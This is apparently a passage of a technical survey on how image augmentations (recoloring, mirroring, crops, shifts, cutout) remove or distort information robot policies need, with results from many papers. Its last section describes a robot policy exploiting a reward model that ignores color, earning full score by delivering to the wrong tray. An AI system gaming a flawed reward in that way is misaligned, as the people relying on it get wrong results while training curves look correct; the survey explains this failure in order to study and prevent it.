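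A likely reason is that multiplying the saturation of a whole image usually preserves which objects are more saturated than others. The red object stays more saturated than the pink one unless the factor is near zero or the colors hit their maximum, so the policy can compare the two. With only one object in view, a policy trained over such wide ranges could have trouble telling red from pink, or brown from orange, since brown is roughly a dark orange. Some of this weakness appeared under altered lighting, where the fixed-hue copy succeeded in 72.5% of trials but grasped the wrong object in all 11 failures.

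### A model that confused the colors without augmentation

In this experiment, only the SmolVLA results provide evidence that augmentation causes color-blindness. The π0.5 results neither confirm nor contradict that finding, because π0.5 was already close to guessing when trained on the original images. It succeeded in 38 of 80 two-ball trials and took the wrong ball in 35, so random hues could not reduce its color discrimination much. The fixed-hue recipe didn't help π0.5 either. In ordinary light, all 39 failures of the copy trained with that recipe were wrong-ball grasps.

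Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the pretraining of π0.5 is to blame, but other work makes that doubtful. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 scenes with three objects of the same kind that differed in attributes such as color, size, shape or material. The instruction named the right object by its attribute. After brief fine-tuning, the arm reached the right object in 81% of 100 episodes, against about 33% for guessing. That figure combines several attributes, so color might have been the weakest of them. But *WorldAug* (2026) tested π0.5 with six distractors and found it better at using color than shape. It succeeded in 72.22% of trials when the distractors had the target's shape in other colors, and in 16.67% when they had its color in other shapes.

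Pretrained π0.5 can evidently learn to use color, so something in the fine-tuning or the set-up of the two-ball task may have prevented it. One possibility is that the policy could distinguish the colors but didn't follow the instruction. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the instruction, π0.5 still reached for an object in all 100 scenes and lifted one in 64. A policy that tends so strongly to grab something would appear color-blind in the two-ball task even if it could tell the colors apart.

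### Random textures in simulators

Color jitter preserves the difference in hue between two objects, but texture randomization in a simulator can remove even that difference, because designers often sample each object's color separately. A policy trained on separately sampled colors can't rely on any relation between them.

Tobin and colleagues could do without color because they defined every target by its shape. Each of their eight detectors located one solid, such as a pyramid or a hexagonal prism, among up to ten distractors from the same set of shapes. On real webcam images of the object alone, average errors ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 cm, and the detectors were accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects in clutter. Partly hiding the object made little difference for most shapes, but the tetrahedron's average error was 3.2 cm, compared with 1.0 cm when it was in full view among distractors.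 A few large errors could account for that average, but the detectors also couldn't use color, which is a natural fallback when part of a shape is hidden.

*Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements et al., 2019) defines visual randomization as changing how states look without changing the rewards or the effects of actions. It should not affect the agent's policy, whereas the agent should adapt to randomized physics. Visual randomization is therefore harmless by definition, but the designer still has to check whether a particular color change fits that definition.

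Their own experiments varied background colors, which should be safe, but wide variation still hurt learning. In Cartpole, a simple game of balancing a pole on a cart, an agent learned more slowly when the background could take an eighth of all possible colors, and it also ended up with a worse policy when the range grew to half. In a car-racing game with every background color allowed, the randomized agent failed to learn at all. So here too, poor scores after heavy color randomization don't show that a task needs color.

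Randomization can also fail to remove a feature. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* examines networks that learn by picking the true future frame of a simulated video from a set of candidates. If each video keeps one random texture throughout, the network can easily find the right frame by matching textures, so it can learn to represent texture in detail. Matching textures no longer works when the future frame is rendered with a different random texture, and features learned this way depended much less on texture. The effect of random textures therefore depends on whether texture helps with the training task, as well as on how widely it varies.

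### Hue ranges that preserve the task

In some tasks, only color distinguishes the objects' roles. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) had a robot stack objects of various shapes, placing a red one on a blue one with a green one as a distractor. A vision-based policy learned this in simulation by imitating an expert policy that had direct access to the objects' positions. The team randomized colors, textures, lighting and camera positions so that the policy would also work on real robots.

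They made an exception for the three objects. Everything else in the scene received a random color or one of 117 textures. The three objects never received a texture, and each kept its hue within a band:

- from −35 to 35 degrees for red
- from 95 to 165 degrees for green
- from 200 to 270 degrees for blue

Color jitter also shifted the hue of the finished images by up to 15 degrees in either direction. The team chose this range by eye, keeping it small enough that each object stayed close to its original color.

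The hue bands remain separate even in the worst case. Green and blue are the closest pair, 35 degrees apart. If jitter shifts the bluest green toward blue in one image and the greenest blue toward green in another, they are still 5 degrees apart. Within one image the gap stays at 35 degrees, because jitter shifts both hues together. Tinted light in the simulator could narrow the gap a little further.

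On real robots, the policy succeeded in 67.9% of trials with no real training data and in 81.6% after additional training on real episodes. A version trained without image augmentation (color changes and small image shifts) reached 65.7%. The 2.2-point drop from 67.9% was smaller than the differences between individual training runs, so color jitter within these limits was harmless but not clearly useful.

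Lee and colleagues did not train a version with unlimited hues, so their results can't show how badly it would have done. But the task gives a reason to avoid it. If the simulator had swapped the colors of the red and green objects without changing their roles, the expert would still have reached for the object assigned to go on top, but the student would have seen that object as green. With enough such scenes, the student could not have used color to tell which object to pick up.

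OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) limits randomization in another way, using automatic domain randomization, which adjusts the range of each randomized property according to how well the model performs. For the vision model, every range starts at zero. The procedure repeatedly picks one property, sets it to the edge of its current range, draws the other properties at random and measures how often the model's estimates of quantities such as position and orientation are accurate enough. The range widens by a step if the average rate is above an upper threshold and narrows if it is below a lower one.

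Applied to hue, this procedure should stop widening the range once the model begins to confuse the cube's faces, which have the same shape but different colors. The procedure protects only what the designer measures. A vision model scored only on the cube's position could pass every check while the range grew to include every hue.

### Policies that depend on color too much

Varying color too little can cause the opposite failure. In *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained policies in simulation for eight tasks, several of which involve picking up a cube, and transferred them to real robots. Their method, Maniwhere, handled colorful distractors and changes to the table and background, but it failed when the target object changed color. The team's attention maps suggest that the policy became more sensitive to the target's color because it focused on the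 target and ignored the rest of the scene. The team reports no success rate for targets that changed color, so the severity of the failure is unknown.

The list of randomized properties includes camera angles, cube size and joint friction, but not object colors. If the cube is red in every training scene, "go to the red thing" and "go to the cube" earn the same reward, and the data provides no basis for choosing between them. A robot that won't lift a blue cube is behaving correctly if its job is to lift only the red one. Varying the cube's color during training teaches the robot to lift the cube whatever its color, so the designer has to know whether that is the intended job.

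*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured the same dependence on two real robots. Policies trained only on recorded demonstrations never succeeded on recolored objects. The team then used a video generator to redraw the recordings with new colors, materials and backgrounds but the original outlines, and trained on equal parts original and redrawn episodes. Success on recolored objects rose to 42.9% on one robot and 47.5% on the other, and performance with the original colors held up. The recorded arm movements stayed the same, but a language model rewrote the instructions to match the new images, so a black bowl redrawn in red became a "red metal bowl". Color words therefore kept their meaning, unlike in the two-ball task.

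Even wide color jitter can help when the target's color doesn't matter. *ExoGS* (2026), which trains robot policies partly on rendered scenes, found that wide color jitter gave the largest overall gain among the augmentations it compared, because rendered colors and lighting still differed from real ones. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026), changing the scene's appearance raised success by an average of 10 percentage points across tasks. Varying the target's color independently lowered success by about 4 points more for one type of policy than for another, although the uncertainty range for that difference runs from almost nothing to more than 8 points.

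A single task can require a robot to ignore the color of one object and act on the color of another. For example, a kitchen robot may have to handle a pot of any color but also respond to whether a stove light is red or green. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) pursues this combination by randomizing color only inside selected object regions.

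## Mirror images and the meaning of left and right

Mirroring doubles a dataset with almost no effort, and many scenes look just as natural when mirrored. But a reflection also reverses the direction the robot should move, swaps "left" and "right" in descriptions of the scene and, on a two-armed robot, switches the arm that should act. Because reflection follows an exact rule, a designer can correct all of these labels. Whether the agent learns to ignore left and right or to use them depends on how many of the labels the designer corrects.

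### One episode, mirrored in four stages

Suppose a two-armed robot has a camera on its head and one on each wrist. Two identical bins stand 30 cm from its midline, one on each side, and a cup stands 10 cm to the left of the midline. The instruction is "put the cup in the left bin". The left arm picks up the cup, carries it 20 cm further left and drops it in the bin. The recording contains the camera images, the instruction, the joint angles of both arms and the commands sent to them.

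| What the designer mirrors | What becomes false | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | The action: the cup appears on the right, but the arm reaches left | To ignore which side the cup is on |
| Image and action | The instruction: the cup goes into the right bin, but the text says "left" | To ignore the words "left" and "right" |
| Image, action and instruction | The robot state and camera names: the head camera shows the right arm holding the cup, but the joint angles and wrist views put it in the left | To ignore which arm the joint angles and wrist views belong to |
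| All of these, plus robot state and camera assignment | None of these labels | To mirror its behavior when the scene is mirrored |

Suppose the demonstrations have equally many cups on each side, and the designer flips half of the images but leaves the actions unchanged. A cup on the left is then paired with a leftward reach in the original images and a rightward reach in the flipped ones. Under squared error, the best single prediction is a reach to the midline, where there is no cup. Training gives the network the same target for an image and its reflection, so it learns a harmful invariance. If every demonstrated cup were on the left, the labels would not conflict, but the policy could fit them perfectly by always reaching left.

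Mirroring the action as well corrects the reach, but not the choice of bin. With the same picture and instruction, the cup now goes into the left bin in half the examples and the right bin in the other half, so the word "left" no longer indicates which bin to use. The robot would pick up the cup reliably and then choose a bin at random, much as the ball-picker in the recoloring example chose between balls. A reward model trained on these clips with their old instructions and scores would also give scores that don't depend on the word.

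Changing the instruction to "right bin" corrects the text, but the joint angles still describe a left arm stretched toward the left bin, and the close-up of the cup is still labeled as coming from the left wrist camera. The head camera can show which arm holds the cup, but when something blocks its view, the policy has to rely on inputs it learned to discount during training.

When the designer mirrors everything, the training target is an equivariance:

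$$\pi^*(g\,o,\;g\,\ell,\;g\,s)=g\,\pi^*(o,\ell,s),$$

where π* is the correct policy, o the images, ℓ the instruction, s the robot state and g the reflection. The equivariant policy has to tell left from right, because a mirrored scene calls for a different action. As with optimality invariance, the equation is an assumption about the task, and it can be false.

Applying g to an action takes some care, because only some of its numbers change sign. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDuo*, give the rule for a gripper with position t and rotation matrix R:

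$$t^*=E\,t,\qquad R^*=E\,R\,E,\qquad E=\mathrm{diag}(-1,1,1),$$

where the first axis points sideways in the camera's view. Sideways movement reverses, while vertical and forward movement do not. Rotation about the sideways axis stays the same, and rotation about the other two axes reverses. Opening and closing the gripper is unaffected. The rule depends on the camera because flipping an image reflects the scene through a plane that runs through the camera, which may not be the robot's midline. The team removes most of this dependence by measuring movements from the gripper's starting pose.

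### How robots and vehicles relabel a flip

*Green-VLA* (2026), which describes a policy for a humanoid robot, makes every change listed in the table's last row. It flips the two wrist-camera streams and exchanges them, flips the head camera, exchanges the left and right limbs, and reverses the relevant sideways rotations of the torso, neck and arms. It also swaps "left" and "right" in the task text. Mirroring episodes and playing some backward expanded 48 hours of recordings to 167. The original recordings and one mirrored copy of each come to 96 hours, so the other 71 must come from reversal. The team reverses only tasks that are physically reversible, and changes the text of those episodes to match ("pick" becomes "place").

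*Green-VLA* relies on what it calls the robot's "approximate bilateral symmetry". *RoboSTD* (2026), which turns one arm's demonstrations into demonstrations for the other, lists the conditions for a simple mirroring rule. The arms must be kinematically symmetric, their joints must be in the same order, and their zero positions must be mirror images. If the zero positions aren't mirror images, swapping the joint angles produces a pose that doesn't match the mirrored picture.

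Camera assignment was already a concern in imitation learning for cars. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) flips half of the center camera's frames and negates their steering angles, which balances left and right turns. It does not flip the side cameras' frames. Each side view comes with a steering correction specific to its side, and a flipped left view looks like a right view, so it would carry the wrong correction. Swapping the two cameras' labels would also have solved the problem.

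The number of labels that need correcting depends on the network's inputs. In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated robot that must reach given coordinates in an unfamiliar building. They mirrored the training data for its visual odometry, the network that estimates how far the robot moved between two camera frames. Because this network receives no instructions that would need rewriting, they only had to flip both frames, swap the turn-left and turn-right commands, and negate the sideways shift and the change of heading. The team justified the mirroring by noting that architects often prepare mirror-image floor plans.

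Flipping frames during training raised navigation success from 72.1% to 73.5%, a gain no larger than the variation between runs. Success reached 75.7% when the team also flipped the frames during navigation, reversed the resulting estimate and averaged it with the estimate from the unflipped frames. This averaging uses the equivariance directly and would be meaningless without the reversal.

Partsey and colleagues also tried reversing the order of the two frames of a turn and negating every component of the movement. This lowered success to 69.5%, possibly because the labels were slightly wrong. If the robot slips sideways while turning 30 degrees, the reverse movement is not exactly the negative of the original, because the robot measures the slip from a different heading.

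### Swapping the words

In *AlphaNav*, Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that follows written directions through simulated buildings using one forward camera. They mirrored half of the training examples by flipping the current and remembered frames, negating the bearing of the route and exchanging "left" and "right" in the text. An automated check found a direction word in 50,496 of 57,513 instructions, or 87.8%. If they had not changed the text, about 44% of the training examples would have paired a mirrored building with unmirrored directions.

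Swapping twice should restore the original text, and it did in all but one of the 50,496 cases. The exception contained the misspelling "leFt", which came back with a small f. This check catches swaps that lose information, but it doesn't show whether the swap changed the correct words. If the rule had turned "stop right before the door" into "stop left before the door", a second swap would have restored the sentence and the check would have passed. Karim and colleagues use a separate rule to leave "right" alone when it means "directly". "Left" and "right" also aren't directions in phrases like "the cup left on the table" and "the right size of screw".

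The rule also leaves compass words unchanged. That is usually harmless for a robot without a compass, but "go north, then turn left toward the west wing" would become "go north, then turn right toward the west wing", which contradicts itself because a right turn from north leads east.

The team also tested whether its policies used direction words. In 389 episodes whose first clause contained a direction word, they swapped "left" and "right" in that clause, left the building unchanged, and counted how often the robot's first turn reversed. The turn reversed in 44% of episodes for a baseline model and in 21% for a model that had also trained on random starting headings. The swap lowered their success rates by 8.5 and 4.1 percentage points, respectively.

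A perfect policy might score below 100% on this test, because a corridor may offer only one way to turn. The scores also don't isolate the effect of mirroring. Every model except the baseline trained with mirroring, and the less responsive model differs from the baseline in random headings as well. Correct relabeling should not make a policy less responsive to direction words, so the lower score is a reason to run a comparison that isolates mirroring.

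Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, compared training with and without mismatched text, although their network is not a robot policy. It receives a photograph, an edited version and the editing instruction, and marks the pixels that the edit changed. During training, they flipped both images and the target mask but left the instruction unchanged. For a robot policy, this would correspond to mirroring the image and action but not the words. They audited the training samples and found side-specific wording in 5.728% of them. Because each sample was flipped with a probability of one half, about 2.864% of samples paired mirrored images with an instruction that named the original side.

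They then retrained the network without flipping those samples and compared its output with human-drawn masks on 1,500 image pairs from each of two collections. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and falsely marked pixels.

| Collection | All samples eligible for flipping | No flips for side-specific text | Categories improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyEdit | 77.35% | 78.66% | 10 of 11 |
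| CrispEdit-2M | 72.05% | 72.62% | 4 of 5 |

In both collections, only background edits got worse, by less than a point. The improvement on AnyEdit is surprisingly large for so few samples. If side-specific instructions are as common in the test as in training, and retraining helped nothing else, F1 on those instructions would have had to rise by about 23 points. It seems more likely that consistent text made the network rely more on instructions in general, or that the two training runs differed by chance.

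Other designers prevent the mismatch. *Referee Can Play* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) optimizes images to match a caption, and it drops horizontal flips because captions may mention left or right. *SVQA-R1* (2025) trains models to answer questions about images. It flips the image and changes the question-answer pair to match, so an accurate model has to change its answer from "left" to "right".

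The way networks learn left and right also gives a reason to expect damage from flipping images without changing their captions. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small networks to match captions to images made of a single row of ten pixels. Each two-object caption stated which object was on the left. In a one-layer version, one attention head (a component that selects which parts of the input to use) mostly selected the object on the right, whatever it was, while the others favored the left. When they removed the position signal behind this bias, the network's accuracy at telling left from right fell to about 50%. A network that treated every image and its reflection alike could not have such a bias. The researchers did not train with flips, but flipping images without changing the captions would work against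 the asymmetry their networks needed.

### What correct relabeling still misses

A mirrored photograph may show things that don't occur in the real world, even if every label is correct. *Visual Chirality* (2020) found that text, watches, shirt collars and facial features can reveal that a photograph has been mirrored. Cameras and file compression also leave subtle traces in the pixels that can reveal a flip. If a robot is told to use the bin marked "paper", mirroring the image makes the lettering unreadable, and no change to the action or instruction can fix that.

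These clues may also let a network recognize mirrored images and learn one behavior for them and another for ordinary images. Wrong labels on the mirrored copies would then do less harm, but correct labels would also help less. *REKI* mirrors half of the fine-tuning samples, swaps their arms and wrist cameras, and makes the distinction explicit by starting the instruction with a tag that marks the world as mirrored. The evaluation uses only the ordinary world, so the policy does not have to treat backward lettering as normal.

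Traffic signs are harder, because a mirrored sign may look like a different real one. In *CURE-TSR* (2017), a study of sign recognition, adding horizontally and vertically flipped images lowered accuracy by more than 6.5%, mainly because many signs are asymmetric. For one sign, a simple classifier learned a template with two crossing diagonal lines instead of a single diagonal. On European signs, one diagonal means no parking and two crossing ones mean no stopping.

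Traffic rules can also make a mirrored road image wrong in one country and useful in another. A flipped image of an American highway shows cars driving on the left, which is the wrong side for a car that will stay in America. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) used such images to adapt steering networks to left-hand driving. Training on flipped American data alone led to misinterpretations. Pretraining on flipped data and then fine-tuning on real left-hand driving data worked better. It reduced squared steering error by 15.83% for one network architecture and 7.18% for another, compared with fine-tuning a network pretrained on unflipped data.

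Exact mirror equivariance can rule out the correct action. Suppose a car is in the middle of an empty, unmarked road, and the image of the road is identical to its reflection. The steering angle must then equal its own negative, so it must be zero. The policy has to drive straight down the middle, although the law requires it to move to one side. Likewise, a robot can't favor its right hand for an object exactly on its midline, which rarely matters for a cup but does for right-handed scissors.

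Screws have a handedness too. Turning an ordinary screw clockwise tightens it. Even when a mirrored recording is relabeled correctly by the rule for rotations, it shows a counterclockwise turn under the instruction "tighten the screw". The mirrored thread slants the other way, but if the camera can't resolve it, the screw looks ordinary and the policy learns to loosen it.

Asymmetry in the robot itself measurably reduces performance. *MirrorDuo* trained simulated robot arms on 200 demonstrations from one side of the workspace, plus mirrored copies with correctly transformed images, states and actions. The robot's wrist sticks out to the right, but in the mirrored images it sticks out to the left. *MirrorDuo* then tested a Diffusion Policy on both sides of the workspace.

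| Task | Training | Demonstrated side | Mirrored side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a nut over a peg | Mirrored copies | 86% | 46% |
| Fitting a nut over a peg | Also blending in random images | 83% | 79% |
| Fitting a nut over a peg | Also starting from a pretrained image encoder | 95% | 93% |
| Loading a coffee machine | Mirrored copies | 66% | 21% |
| Loading a coffee machine | Also blending in random images | 66% | 35% |
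| Loading a coffee machine | Also starting from a pretrained image encoder | 62% | 33% |

The mirrored copies had the same labels in every row, so the differences within each task come from how well the network handled small visual mismatches. Blending in random images, an augmentation that teaches a network to ignore appearance, closed most of the gap on the peg task, but the gap on the coffee task stayed large. Transfer became much harder when the team moved the camera back, because the wider view also showed the robot's asymmetric elbow and shoulder.

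## Crops, shifts and erased patches

Cropping, shifting or partly erasing an image can remove information that mirroring would keep, but the action and reward recorded with the image stay the same. If the agent needed that information, the training example still gives the right answer but lacks the evidence for it.

### How often an object at the edge disappears

The two standard recipes from 2020 remove different amounts of the image. For Walker Walk, Laskin and colleagues rendered frames of 100 by 100 pixels and cut a random 84-by-84 patch from each, which allows 17 positions per axis. Kostrikov and colleagues began with 84-by-84 frames, added 4 pixels on each side by repeating the outermost pixels, and then cut an 84-by-84 patch. This shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels in either direction, which allows 9 positions per axis.

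If an object fills the three leftmost columns of the frame, RAD's crop removes it whenever the patch starts at column 3 or later (counting from 0), which happens at 14 of the 17 positions, or 82%. DrQ's shift removes it only when the picture moves 3 or 4 pixels to the left, which happens at 2 of the 9 positions, or 22%.

Laskin and colleagues used random translation for their other tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physics problems that includes Walker Walk. Random translation places the whole 100-pixel image somewhere inside an empty 108-pixel frame, so none of the image is lost. The same arithmetic gives the remaining figures in the table.

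| Recipe | Object in the three leftmost columns disappears | 3-by-3 object in a corner disappears | Share of the image that every copy keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD crop, 100 to 84 pixels | 82% | 97% | 46% |
| DrQ shift, 84 pixels padded by 4 | 22% | 40% | 82% |
| RAD translation, 100 pixels inside 108 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

DrQ's padding also distorts edge objects that stay in view. If the image shifts 4 pixels to the right, the repeated column widens the three-column object to seven columns. The object can therefore appear anywhere from zero to seven columns wide under the same label.

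### Training images and the acting agent's view

A hue shift over the full circle leaves no evidence of a lone light's color in any training image. A crop is less destructive, because some images still show the object and the network can learn from those. Suppose a robot must stop if a marker stands at the left edge, and half of all scenes contain the marker. With RAD's crop, 45% of the training images that show no marker come from scenes that had one, compared with 18% with DrQ's shift. The network may be able to use a landmark, such as the robot's base, to work out where the patch started and whether the marker could have been in view, but it can't tell whether the part that was cropped out contained a marker.

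The images the agent receives when it acts may matter more. DrQ transforms only the stored images used for training, so the acting agent receives the whole 84-pixel frame, including the marker. An agent trained on RAD's crops also needs 84-pixel input when it acts, but the paper does not specify how to reduce the 100-pixel frame to that size. The obvious choice is a center crop, which removes 8 columns on each side. The acting agent would then never see the marker, so no policy could choose correctly in more than half of the scenes.

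### Places in the frame

Sometimes the goal is a location in the frame rather than an object. Suppose a fixed camera looks down on a gripper that must stop above an unmarked spot. If the table's edge is visible, a random shift moves the edge and the gripper together, so the network can still use the distance between them. If the background is blank, the network can locate the gripper only by its position in the frame, which a random shift makes unreliable.

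If all positions are about equally common, a network trained with squared error does best by learning the average of the correct outputs for nearby positions, up to 4 pixels away with DrQ's shift. When the correct movement is proportional to the gripper's distance from the spot, the errors on the two sides cancel and the average is right. When the correct action changes abruptly, for example because the gripper may descend only on one side of an invisible line, the average blurs the boundary over about 8 pixels, or about 16 with RAD's crop. RAD's translation avoids the problem in most scenes, because the network can tell from the width of the empty margin how far the image has moved.

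Some policies output a location in the image, such as the pixel where the gripper should close. If the designer shifts the image, they must also shift the label by the same number of pixels, just as they must mirror the steering angle when they mirror an image of a road.

### Motion across stacked frames

A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so RAD and DrQ agents receive three consecutive frames stacked together. Suppose a ball moves 2 pixels to the right in each frame. Shifting all three frames by the same amount preserves this motion. If each frame had its own random shift of up to 4 pixels in either direction, the ball would appear to move left between two frames in 21 of the 81 possible combinations, or 26%, and to stand still in another 7. The network could correct for these shifts by comparing a fixed background across frames, unless that background was blank.

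Laskin and colleagues prevent this by drawing one random transform for each stack. They call this consistency crucial but report no run without it, so the damage from using different transforms within a stack is unknown. A state and its successor can safely receive different shifts, because the critic evaluates each stack separately.

### Cutout

Cutout, another of RAD's transforms, covers a random rectangle of the image with black or a random color. In Laskin and colleagues' published code, each side of the rectangle is between 4 and 24 pixels long. On an 84-by-84-pixel image, the rectangle completely covers a given 3-by-3-pixel object near the middle about 3% of the time. The rectangle covers the same area in every stacked frame, so the earlier frames don't reveal what is behind it.

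Cutout hides any one small object far less often than RAD's crop hides an object at the edge, but it can also cover the center of the image, which the crop always keeps. The rectangle is usually visible, so a network can learn to treat the covered area as unknown, whereas a crop leaves no sign that an object was removed. A designer can also keep the rectangle off important areas by using a mask that marks the pixels to which the agent's output is most sensitive.

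Black cutout had no consistent effect on the video game scores reported by Laskin and colleagues. With 200 training levels, it raised the PPO agent's test score on StarPilot, a shooting game, from 20.3 to 24.5, but lowered the score on BigFish from 4.3 to 3.3. With 100 levels, it raised the BigFish score from 1.9 to 2.9. The player in BigFish is a fish that must eat smaller fish, so a rectangle that covers half of a large fish could make it look safe to eat. But because the effect changed direction between the two settings and each score is an average of only three runs, the drop on BigFish is weak evidence that the transform hid something important, as with color jitter.

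### Getting the benefit without the erasure

Cropping both moves the picture and removes its border. Laskin and colleagues tested these two effects separately. One transform blacked out the border that a crop would have removed and left the rest in place. The other, random translation, moved the picture without removing anything. Nearly all of the gain came from translation, and blacking out the border had little effect. On two tasks, Cartpole and Cheetah, even translating the image within a frame 2 pixels larger clearly improved on no augmentation. At least on these benchmarks, a designer can get most of the benefit of cropping without deleting any part of the image.

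Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Better with Less*, studied how strong a transform should be. They define its hardness by taking a policy π that trained without augmentation and comparing its average score R on original and transformed images:

$$\text{hardness}=\frac{R(\pi,\ \text{original images})}{R(\pi,\ \text{transformed images})}.$$

A hardness of 1 means that the transform does not affect the policy, and 2 means that it halves the score. The team built three adjustable transforms. One moved the picture, one cropped it and moved the remaining patch, and one padded it and shrank it back to the original size. They applied these to DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ, on Control Suite tasks such as catching a ball in a cup, with ten training runs per setting. When the team raised the hardness but kept the variety of the transforms constant, scores after 500,000 steps fell steeply.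 Beyond a certain point, agents did worse than with no augmentation. At equal hardness, allowing more directions of movement improved the scores.

The team measured hardness directly only on Cartpole Balance, an easy task, because the measurement requires a policy that works without augmentation, and many of these tasks have no such policy. On Cartpole Balance, hardness rose roughly in line with the number of pixels moved or removed, so the team used that number as a substitute on the other tasks.

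High hardness also doesn't show that a transform erases information the task needs, because the transformed images may only be unfamiliar to the policy. Grayscale, for example, would count as infinitely hard for the LIBERO-Spatial policy trained on original images, although a policy can do those tasks without color. High hardness is still a reason to expect difficult training.

Ma and colleagues argue that cropping does little harm in the Control Suite because the agent stays at the center of the image, but that it could do more in realistic scenes with relevant objects near the boundary. They also discuss an earlier comparison on Control Suite tasks, in which cropping to 84 pixels worked better from 100-pixel frames than from 88-pixel frames. The crop from 100 pixels is the more destructive of the two, since a crop from 88 pixels would lose the three-column object only 40% of the time. They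 attribute its better performance to the edges being mostly irrelevant in those tasks and the larger frame allowing more movement.

Random PadResize, an alternative to DrQ's shift, adds a random number of pixels to each side of the image and then shrinks it to its original size, so the entire scene stays in view. The two methods were compared in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the agent had to follow a winding road without hitting other vehicles.

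| Augmentation | Average score after 100,000 steps | Average score after 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 92.5 |
| DrQ shift | 99.7 | 217.8 |
| Random PadResize | 110.8 | 227.7 |

The team attributes PadResize's improvement over DrQ's shift to the preserved borders, which is plausible. But PadResize also varies the scale of the scene, which could have helped on its own, and the gap is small compared with the variation between runs. The shift more than doubled the unaugmented score after 200,000 steps, so any harm from lost borders was much smaller than the shift's benefit. Varying the scale also carries a risk, because another car's apparent size is a cue to its distance.

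There is little direct evidence about objects at the edge of the frame. Ma et al. and the RAD and DrQ papers don't report experiments that place an object the agent needs at the edge and then vary the crop. The 82% and 22% calculated above measure only how often an object disappears, and how much this would lower a policy's success is unknown.

### Why small movements help

It is puzzling that random shifts help at all, because the agents in these benchmarks sit at the center of the frame and their networks use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every location. If the picture moves, the filters' responses should move with it. *Understanding the Mechanism behind Data Augmentation's Success on Image-based RL*, a short report on work in progress by Klee, Walters and Platt, examined SAC agents trained with and without random shifts, comparing their features before and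 after test images were shifted by 1 to 4 pixels. In the final convolutional layer, the features of agents trained with shifts moved more exactly with the picture, but they also changed less overall.

Those two seemingly conflicting results can both hold if the features vary smoothly across the image, since a smooth pattern looks much like a slightly shifted copy of itself. Klee and colleagues suggest that smooth features are easier for the network's later layers to use, but point out that the network also becomes less precise about where things are. Smoothness is probably not the whole explanation, because when they smoothed the features by other means, such as blurring them or randomly switching some off during training, the agents matched those trained with shifts in only some tasks.

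*Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) proposes a more targeted way to smooth features, a layer called LIX that randomly mixes each feature with its neighbors and leaves the image unchanged. Unlike random shifts, LIX does not need the image border to be uninformative. In Ma and colleagues' comparison on 12 Control Suite tasks, an adaptive version of LIX averaged 586 points and DrQ-v2 averaged 548. This supports the view that much of the benefit comes from smoothing, although DrQ-v2 did far better on one task, Finger Turn Easy.

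Large shifts and rotations, however, move features too far for smoothness to compensate. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, use this to explain a failure of SVEA, an earlier method that gives augmented images only to the critic. The actor shares the critic's convolutional encoder, which turns images into features, but trains on images without the strong transforms. It can therefore cope with transformed images only if the encoder's output stays the same. This is possible for color, because filters can learn to respond equally to a red edge and a green one. But when an edge moves or rotates, the response moves too, and the actor receives features it has never trained on.

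Their method, SADA, trains the actor and the critic on both plain and strongly augmented images. It keeps training stable by using only plain images when computing the critic's targets and when the critic evaluates the actor's choices. The team trained agents on six Control Suite tasks with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 180 degrees and strong changes of appearance. The average scores on transformed test scenes were as follows.

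| Method | Shifted and rotated scenes | Scenes with changed colors or backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 184 | 322 |
| DrQ with every input strongly augmented | 217 | 246 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 |
| SADA without augmentation of the critic | 655 | 432 |
| SADA | 690 | 658 |

The actions chosen by SVEA agents also varied much more under shifts and rotations than under color changes, as the explanation predicts. The impossibility applies only to the encoder's output, and SADA shows that the later layers can learn to compensate. A convolutional encoder therefore probably retains much of the information about position after training with large shifts, even if the policy has learned to ignore it. Retraining only the later layers might restore the policy's use of position, though Almuzairee and colleagues did not test this.

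SADA also relies on a designer prior, the assumption that a scene has the same value after any of these transforms. This is reasonable if rotation represents a tilted camera. But an image of a standing walker rotated by 90 degrees resembles an image of a fallen walker, and the two situations require different actions. The floor rotates with the walker, so the agent can still distinguish the two images if the floor is in view.

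## Invariances imposed on a learned reward

A harmful invariance does more damage in a reward model than in a policy because it affects every policy later trained on the reward, including those trained on unaugmented images. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues note in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) that flaws in a reward model "directly propagate" to the policy.

The failure is also harder to notice in a learned reward. When random recoloring left a robot unable to tell red from blue, Watanabe and colleagues could detect the problem by counting the wrong balls. But suppose a robot must deliver parts to a red tray, and the reward model gives a score of 1 for a delivery to either that tray or a blue one nearby. A policy that always delivers to the blue tray earns the full score. Its training curve looks like a correct policy's, so the designer learns of the mistake only by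 watching the robot or scoring it some other way.

If the reward ignores color, a policy that distinguishes colors perfectly can choose the correct tray less often than a color-blind policy, which has to guess. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a delivery to a blue tray ten steps away is worth 0.90, and a delivery to a red tray twenty steps away is worth 0.82. The policy therefore learns to use whichever tray is nearer. If the red tray is correct but the blue one is usually nearer, the policy usually delivers to the wrong tray, and further training makes it do so more consistently.

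### Comparing a red goal with a blue one

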